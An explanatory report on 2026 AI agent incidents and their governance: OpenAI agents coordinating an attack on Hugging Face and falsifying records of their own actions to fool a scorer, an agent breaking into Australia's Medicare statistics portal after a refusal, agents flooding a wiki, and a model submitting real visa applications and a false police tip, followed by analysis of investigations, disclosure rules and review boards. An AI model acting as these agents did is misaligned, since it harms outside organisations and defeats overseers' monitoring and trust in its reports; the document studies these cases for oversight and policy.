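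The investigators had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, that no critical steps were missing between June 26 and July 6, and that the company had never intended to release the research model. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn even from its own researchers. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until July 20, a day after agents gained enough control of the system to alter the board. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter it, but can't rule it out.

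The three researchers could not read all of the transcripts, which numbered more than a thousand and were often millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but the analysis did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the act was, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

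GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up roughly 5% of the agents. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The numbers that follow therefore deserve some caution, especially those that required judging an agent's motives.

### Where the outside account went further

Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never found the main message board. METR counted about 1,200 that used it. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, which is worrying if we hope that agents will restrain one another.

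The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, and they hoped to find out how it worked. The researchers told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that nearly all the agents' effort went into making their flags look legitimate.

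OpenAI's summary for general readers partly agrees, noting that many agents kept going after they had the right flag. METR's evidence is also mixed. Its analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the peak hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Nobody checked these labels carefully. The difference in motive still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would help against agents that want to steal them but not against agents that already have them and want to deceive whoever checks their work.

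The scorer the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. Checking only the flag also casts doubt on some of the scores. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, but OpenAI's models failed only 22% of the tasks. If the estimate is right, the models probably reached some correct answers by unintended routes that the scorer did not detect.

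The two reports are hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, in which an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. OpenAI may mean only that agents did not manage to edit the logs afterwards, which agrees with METR's findings. All the false entries that the researchers noticed were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer rather than at people. But a more ambitious version could fool a monitor that relies on such records, and METR concedes that it might have missed one.

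METR also describes agents that accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active. METR also found refusals, including a veto that stopped an agent from emailing a dataset's owner under dubious circumstances, but concluded that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, which suggests that an easy way to report problems might help.

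### The dispute over independence

Critics, including some who praised the researchers' work, say these terms meant the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to a narrow set of questions and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It also decided whether the researchers could return, and it can decide whether to invite them next time. The critics say OpenAI gets credit for an independent investigation without undergoing one, and that other industries would not call such an arrangement independent. Some want investigators with legal powers, like those who examine air accidents.

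The drafting process gives this argument some support. OpenAI commented on or redacted drafts over more than three weeks, and in response the researchers corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30, so they had to paraphrase some of the others.

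The researchers disclosed all this themselves. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They still stand by their substantive conclusions, and say that apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also say that OpenAI answered their questions freely, raised the limits on their use of its models and twice invited them back when the data proved incomplete. They think the exercise sets an excellent precedent.

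The critics are right about the terms, but those terms don't necessarily make the findings unreliable. The report includes material that OpenAI had little reason to want published, such as the falsified records and the failure of every agent to alert a person. The researchers also showed that OpenAI's early data was inadequate, and got better data. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because the company had ruled that subject out before the work began. "Independent investigation" does not mean here that outsiders cleared OpenAI's security team.

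### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had described a more thorough kind of investigation on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would ask what drove the agents' behaviour, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's fixes would address the causes.

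| Access METR proposed | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | Outside the scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the scope |

The last two kinds of access would have helped to test OpenAI's explanation. The company found that bad behaviour increased during a training run and that training sometimes rewarded it, which makes a causal link plausible. Researchers could try to establish that link by training similar models with and without the suspect tasks and comparing how often each leaves its sandbox. They could also run the research model on tasks it can solve, to see how much the impossible ones mattered. This second test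 would mean running a dangerous model again, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to hesitate, but tight isolation might make it safe enough.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a quicker, narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits that description fairly well. As far as is publicly known, no deeper investigation into the causes has followed.

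### What OpenAI changed

In July, OpenAI (2026) promised to conduct its review with outside advisers and under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then introduced stricter controls. By late August, OpenAI had identified remedies for most of the failures, but many of those remedies were unfinished.

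| What failed | OpenAI's remedy | Status in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls | Being introduced |
| Monitoring | Monitors on all tool-using training and tests of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | Required, with coverage still expanding |
| Escalation | Rules on which signs staff must escalate and who can stop a run | Partly in development |
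| Model behaviour | Training to stop safely on broken tasks and distrust unauthorized instructions | Under way |

The stronger isolation and the monitoring seem the most valuable of these, because neither depends on the model behaving well. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal, so that a single flaw can't open a route to the internet. It is also building a way to shut down a whole class of evaluations quickly, which would have been useful on June 27. The training may also help, but graders that reward an agent for stopping when a task is impossible could teach it to give up on hard tasks too. OpenAI has not published results showing how well the graders distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones.

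Few outsiders have checked OpenAI's remedies. The supplier of the flawed internal software made a real but narrow check when it worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and validate the patches. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board committee reviewed the remedies, but both are part of OpenAI. CrowdStrike helped identify improvements, and the METR and Redwood researchers had agreed not to assess them. The four groups that OpenAI announced in November are due to examine its monitoring from inside the company, but no outside body appears to have published a test of the new controls.

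Such a test need not reveal much about OpenAI's systems. Outside researchers could give agents impossible tasks in the rebuilt environment, without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long it takes someone to stop the run.

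## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's review

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records for other cases in which its agents had misbehaved. It found that one had broken into an Australian government website about three weeks before the agents in the Hugging Face case reached the internet. Australia's government, itself a victim of the breach, then reviewed it. OpenAI held most of the evidence about the agent.

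### A research task that went too far

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, 2026).

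This was an unintended action, but unlike Dana's assistant, which misused access it had been given, the agent read files it had no right to, so giving it fewer credentials would not have helped. Cutting it off from the internet would have stopped the breach but also the research. More useful safeguards would have been a limit on what the agent could send to websites, or a monitor that stopped it once it started looking for a way past a refusal.

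OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way to get back in. A spokesperson later told Information Age that the information accessed "included" aggregate health statistics and internal file names. That description is accurate but omits the settings and the test file.

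Ministers called the impact minor. The portal was separate from the main Medicare system, and the information the agent took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's models appeared to have used three other government sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, in an "entirely normal" way. The models obtained only public information from those sites, but trying to reach private data is not normal use, even if the attempt fails.

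### Where the 97 days went

On November 23, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Readers can use Information Age's timeline of these documents to work out how long each stage took, from the breach to the public announcement.

| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had apparently not found the breach |
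| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for 83 of the 97 days. It found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which partly explains why the search took weeks. But the review began only after the Hugging Face incident, and monitoring in June might have caught the agent the same day. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. It may have known for longer, since the documents show only that it had recorded the breach by August 12.

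OpenAI then sent its notice at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told parliament that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon accepted it would have been better to contact government officials directly.

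The government's own delay began at Services Australia, where nobody noticed the email until a daily check almost 36 hours later. Staff started testing the claim after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, September 15, and informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre. That is reasonably quick for a routine tip about a software flaw, and OpenAI had presented it as one by writing about a "security vulnerability".

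The news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute's staff were among the last to hear, although they were probably better placed than most officials to see what an agent forcing its way past a refusal might mean.

Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced the breach on September 24. Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. Keeping a flaw quiet while engineers fix it is normal practice, so the five-day delay was not unreasonable. But the government was also controlling the timing of bad news, though for a much shorter time than OpenAI had.

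### The taskforce and the rapid review

Albanese announced a taskforce to examine the hack urgently. He also announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The forensic team could look for traces of the hack on the government's own systems. Neither group appears to have published separate findings.

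The main published product is a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on the day of the announcement, names four partners: the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. They were to recommend changes in five areas:

- reporting rules for incidents involving AI
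- coordination within government
- AI firms' duties to share information
- whether existing laws and penalties deter such incidents
- the security of government networks

None of the five areas covers whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and the terms mention no power to demand the company's records. The AI Safety Institute was one of several advisers, and the terms give it no task of its own, such as testing the model or a replacement safeguard.

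PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is firmest about disclosure. It finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice "inadequate", though it calls the company's later engagement constructive. This finding is easy to trust because the government had the notification email and knew when it arrived.

The review also criticizes the government, finding that its procedures work well for malicious attacks but do not suit an incident like this one. It also finds that officials were unsure whether the incident was new, which kept them from considering its wider implications early. Anthropic and Microsoft had described a similar problem to NIST, and the Australian incident is a real example of it.

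One can object that the reviewers were judging themselves, because Services Australia had received the email and PM&C answers to the prime minister. Critics make much the same objection to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. However, the reviewers did find fault with their own side, and the tabled emails let outsiders check at least part of the government's conduct. OpenAI has not released similar internal messages showing what its staff did between August 12 and September 10.

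### Questions in parliament

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on October 6. Both companies had declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for October 1, citing short notice, and that hearing never took place. Lawmakers could ask whatever they liked in public, but in practice only if the companies were willing to appear.

The hearing produced an apology and Kwon's admission about the email, but it was less useful for finding out what agents had done. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic said its review of its own transcripts found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems. Lawmakers had no obvious way to check this claim, though it may well be true.

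Kwon also said OpenAI would report data security incidents immediately and would have a system for "immediate intervention" if it found agents capable of unauthorized actions. The value of the first promise depends on which date "immediately" is measured from. If OpenAI had written to Australia on the day it recorded the Medicare breach, the notice would have arrived 29 days earlier but still 54 days after the event. The second promise could shorten those 54 days, but White does not explain what would trigger an intervention. Almost any strong agent with internet access is capable of unauthorized actions, so the system would need a narrower test, such as an attempt to get past a refusal.

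OpenAI had already apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. It also promised money for cyber defence and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). These measures may help Australia resist and handle the next break-in, whoever causes it, but they do little to stop an OpenAI agent from attempting one.

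### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Before Australia knew about the breach, OpenAI had promised clearer rules for disclosing misbehaviour. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and said it would publish a disclosure framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks.

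On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. It explains which kinds of case OpenAI will report, how it decides on disclosure and what each report will include. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. This internal process may matter as much as the public reports, since some staff handling the Hugging Face warning signs did not know what their colleagues had already found.

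By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The Medicare breach dates from the same period, before OpenAI tightened its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face incident. The dates might cluster because the new controls worked, because OpenAI searched those months most thoroughly, or because it had not finished investigating later cases. Nobody can work out a rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched in each month and how it searched them.

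OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, because a company that never searched its old logs would have had nothing to report. But the framework is voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI wrote the definition of a reportable case, applies it, and can change it. The public also learned of the Medicare breach from the prime minister, eight days after the framework appeared. OpenAI may have been waiting for the government to secure the portal. That would have been a good reason to stay silent at that point, but not in August.

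### What Australia could judge without the logs

The government could answer some questions about the breach from its own records, but for others it needed OpenAI's.

| Question | Best source of evidence |
|---|---|
| Was the portal vulnerable, and what data did it hold? | Services Australia |
| When and how did OpenAI report the breach? | The government's emails |
| What did the agent read or change? | The portal's records, if complete, and OpenAI's transcripts |
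| Why did the agent continue after a refusal? | OpenAI's transcripts and training records |
| How many other agents did something similar? | OpenAI's logs, with some traces on other people's systems |
| Would the new safeguards stop a repeat? | Tests inside OpenAI |

Services Australia's own staff and testers confirmed the flaw, so the agency did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of it. The agent's motives are harder to verify independently. A server can record that a visitor asked for a file, but not whether the agent understood that it was breaking in or whether its training had rewarded similar behaviour. The review's executive summary acknowledges that developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave, and it mentions no inspection of OpenAI's logs.

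The reliability of OpenAI's statement that it "found no evidence" of access to patient records also depends on how complete its activity records were and how well it searched them. In the Hugging Face case, the outside researchers at first received transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity, which they discovered by checking a sample themselves. Australia has published no comparable check. OpenAI's statement does have some independent support, because the portal held statistics rather than individual Medicare files. The same statement from a developer would be much less reassuring if the system did hold patient records.

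The count of Australian sites involved also depends on OpenAI's search. In September, the government mentioned the Medicare portal and three other sites. By October 10, OpenAI had reported a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny. The later notice suggests that the company kept looking and reporting, which is to its credit. It also means that the government's first public account was incomplete, which officials could not have known from OpenAI's first email.

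Hugging Face's investigators found an OpenAI address in their own records, and the Nightingale Collective worked from public wiki pages. Australian agencies could similarly investigate by searching their own logs, but only if the logs exist and the agent's traffic is recognizable. Services Australia appears to have missed the June intrusion until OpenAI reported it. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government has since ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems. Better logging on those systems would help with both investigations and defence.

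### The planned law

On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that six obligations are under consideration. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks from their models, quickly notify the government of incidents, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, and adapt to updated standards.

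The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. They ask the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they set no rule or start date. The government has not detailed the financial penalties either. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed law, Albanese did not answer directly.

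The first obligation would probably matter most in a case like this, because it covers models still in development. A law limited to products on sale would not have covered an internal research agent. The planned standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. This would give the government leverage over OpenAI, which has customers there, but little over a foreign developer with no Australian business whose agent reaches the same portal.

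A deadline for reporting incidents could discourage companies from looking for them. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely searches its logs will rarely have anything to report. OpenAI's embarrassment in Australia came from a search it chose to make. The review partly addresses this problem by suggesting protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how the government may use such disclosures. Lawmakers would also need to require companies to monitor their agents, so that companies can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

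The review also asks officials to consider stronger criminal law. Albanese had said in September that the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). But OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, and it is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prosecutors would then not have to argue that an agent's intentions were also the company's.

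Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supports criminal liability for the people who run AI companies because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. But the threat of prosecution could make staff more reluctant to write down what they find, which would undermine the reporting the review is meant to encourage. Limiting the offence to companies that ignore obvious risks or hide incidents would reduce that danger.

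New laws may also duplicate old ones. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, said at an online event that companies calling for regulation may not realize how far existing rules apply to them. She considers cybersecurity frameworks directly relevant to what frontier developers do. If she is right, regulators could act on some of these problems before 2027, although existing frameworks might not give them access to an agent's transcripts.

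In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified much the same gaps in Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists missing powers, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. Australia's six obligations address reporting and independent evaluation but do not include a power to stop a training run or an internal test.

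They also do not explicitly require developers to preserve an agent's transcripts and hand them over after an incident. Independent evaluation cannot replace these records, because an evaluator could test the current version of a model thoroughly without learning what an earlier one did in June. In a failure-to-prevent case, a court could not easily decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps without the same records, including which monitors were running and what they had flagged.

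## Expert review bodies in law: the EU scientific panel and a proposed US board

Australia's review had no stated power to demand OpenAI's records of the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose AI models to hand over information, and a panel of outside experts can prompt the Commission to investigate. The United States has no federal equivalent, but members of Congress have proposed a review board, and a separate bill would give the government early access to new models.

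### Who sits on the EU panel

The scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission can appoint up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is looking for 60 members for its AI expert panel* (2025).

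No member of the EU scientific panel may work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare their interests and any relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Neither OWASP's review board nor OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group publishes anything comparable.

The European Commission lists 60 panel members, most of them academics, and several know AI agents well. Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz co-wrote an influential 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection. Hjalmar Wijk investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT agent. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, one of the four organizations that OpenAI chose in November to assess its models from inside the company.

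These last three show how hard it is to find experts who have seen a developer's internal evidence but don't depend on developers for access. The independence rule covers a member's own contracts, but how it treats an agreement between a developer and the member's organization is less clear. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work, so it could keep Hobbhahn away from questions about OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the panel more independent, but its members would know less about how these companies work.

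### From an alert to evidence

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. An alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and more than half of all members must approve it, or 31 on a full panel.

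An email from a stranger that made Dana's assistant forward her files would harm one firm, which would hardly count as a risk to the whole Union. The panel would have a much better case if the same email worked on every assistant built on a popular model.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert, although the two weeks start only when the Office considers the alert complete. It can close the alert without doing anything, or it can use these powers:

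| Part of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information by a deadline |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wishes |
| Article 93 | Ask for safety measures, or for the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Article 91 would probably cover an agent's transcripts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that the article covers any additional information necessary to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 91* notes that the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a formal request.

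The Office can evaluate a model when such information is insufficient. It can also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Office's access can include source code. This could go further than the outside investigation at OpenAI, in which the researchers could not run the model that did most of the damage. A provider that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

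The panel has much less power of its own. If it needs a company's documents, a third of its members must authorize a request to the AI Office, which can refuse. Even if the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and the two contributors may see what the company sends. If those three found evidence of a serious danger, they would need at least 28 votes from colleagues who had not seen it to issue an alert. METR had a similar problem when only a small group could see the companies' evidence, but it did not have to win a vote.

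The panel also depends on the Commission in less obvious ways. The AI Office helps run its secretariat, and the Commission appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for work the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects a problem the Office has overlooked may therefore have to investigate it unpaid.

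### What the panel has done about agents

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel's members until June 1, 2026, so no panel could send alerts for ten of those 12 months.

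Agents soon became one of the panel's main concerns. On October 9, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. A few days later, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

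The panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every case in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety practices. Asking for every case is especially useful because a company that leaves one out of its answer to the Commission risks a fine, whereas Australia learned of a sixth affected government site only when OpenAI reported it.

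As of early December, the panel does not appear to have published any opinion, recommendation or alert about agents. On November 23 it was still deciding the scope of its first work on loss of control, cyber risk and other subjects. The regulation requires opinions and recommendations to be published, apart from confidential material, but its list of what to publish omits alerts. The panel could therefore have sent an alert without the public knowing.

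The Commission's power over these incidents is also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the rule may not cover future incidents. Herbosch is a member of the panel.

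In that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. If the exemption covers everything an unreleased model does, a company could avoid scrutiny of its most dangerous agents by not releasing them.

### How US developers report incidents now

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead, in May and again in August. The State Department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems.

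This was an unintended action, and a simple safeguard would probably have prevented it. The task needed only the practice form, so Anthropic could have blocked every other site. Training the model to stop when a page fails to load might also have worked, but only if the model recognized the situation.

Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. It also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. As with the Medicare breach, a rule requiring companies to report an incident as soon as they find it would not have helped much.

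The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It had no process yet for receiving such reports, and a few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing one. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

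The three agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody asked for and that undermines the rules or safeguards keeping it within its task or under human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's planted text is the main cause. The definition therefore fills the gap that Anthropic and Microsoft had pointed out to NIST.

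Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. A company could still argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant", and under voluntary guidance the company makes that judgement itself.

The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The June 27 alert at OpenAI, when responders found test agents exchanging messages, would probably have counted as at least a near-miss. The agencies recommend that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. This advice might have helped OpenAI in early July, when it rebuilt an internal service, erasing the agents' messages, and resumed testing.

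### What the Cyber Safety Review Board achieved

The United States has already tried a public review board for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with a mix of 15 senior officials and private experts. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, but unlike that agency, it could not subpoena evidence and relied on companies to cooperate.

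Its best-known review covered a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to read email at 22 organizations, including the State Department. In *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

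The board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation of how the hackers got the key. The company had published a probable explanation, then realized that it had no evidence for part of it. It issued the correction only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

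These were impressive results for a board with no power to compel anyone, but the board never established how the hackers obtained the key. Its work was also easier because the victims included federal agencies, which had their own evidence. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's systems, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies, and never published a report on it.

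| | EU scientific panel | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU legislation | Presidential order |
| Members | 60 outside experts | 15 at launch, officials and private experts |
| Access to company evidence | Through the Commission, which can compel it | Voluntary |
| Main public product | Opinions and recommendations, none yet on agents | Full reports on incidents |
| Period | Since June 2026 | February 2022 to January 2025 |

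### The proposals in Congress

In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed a new cyber and AI review board, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They also proposed safeguards for the federal government's AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

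A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish than the earlier one, which rested on a presidential order, particularly if the bill gave its members fixed terms. The new board would also need the power to subpoena records, since Microsoft cooperated with the earlier board but another developer might not.

The trigger for a review also matters, because a board that could act only after major disruption would miss many of the incidents that reveal how agents behave. Outages are easy to notice, but the visa applications disrupted nothing, and Services Australia appears to have missed the Medicare intrusion for months. If the board had to review every incident, though, it would soon have more work than it could handle, so near-misses would probably have to go to a database first.

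Safeguards for the government's own agents should be easier to enforce. An agency decides what its agents can access, and it can require complete logs when it buys a product. If a federal employee used Dana's assistant, for example, the agency would need no new power over the developer to forbid the assistant from sending files outside the government.

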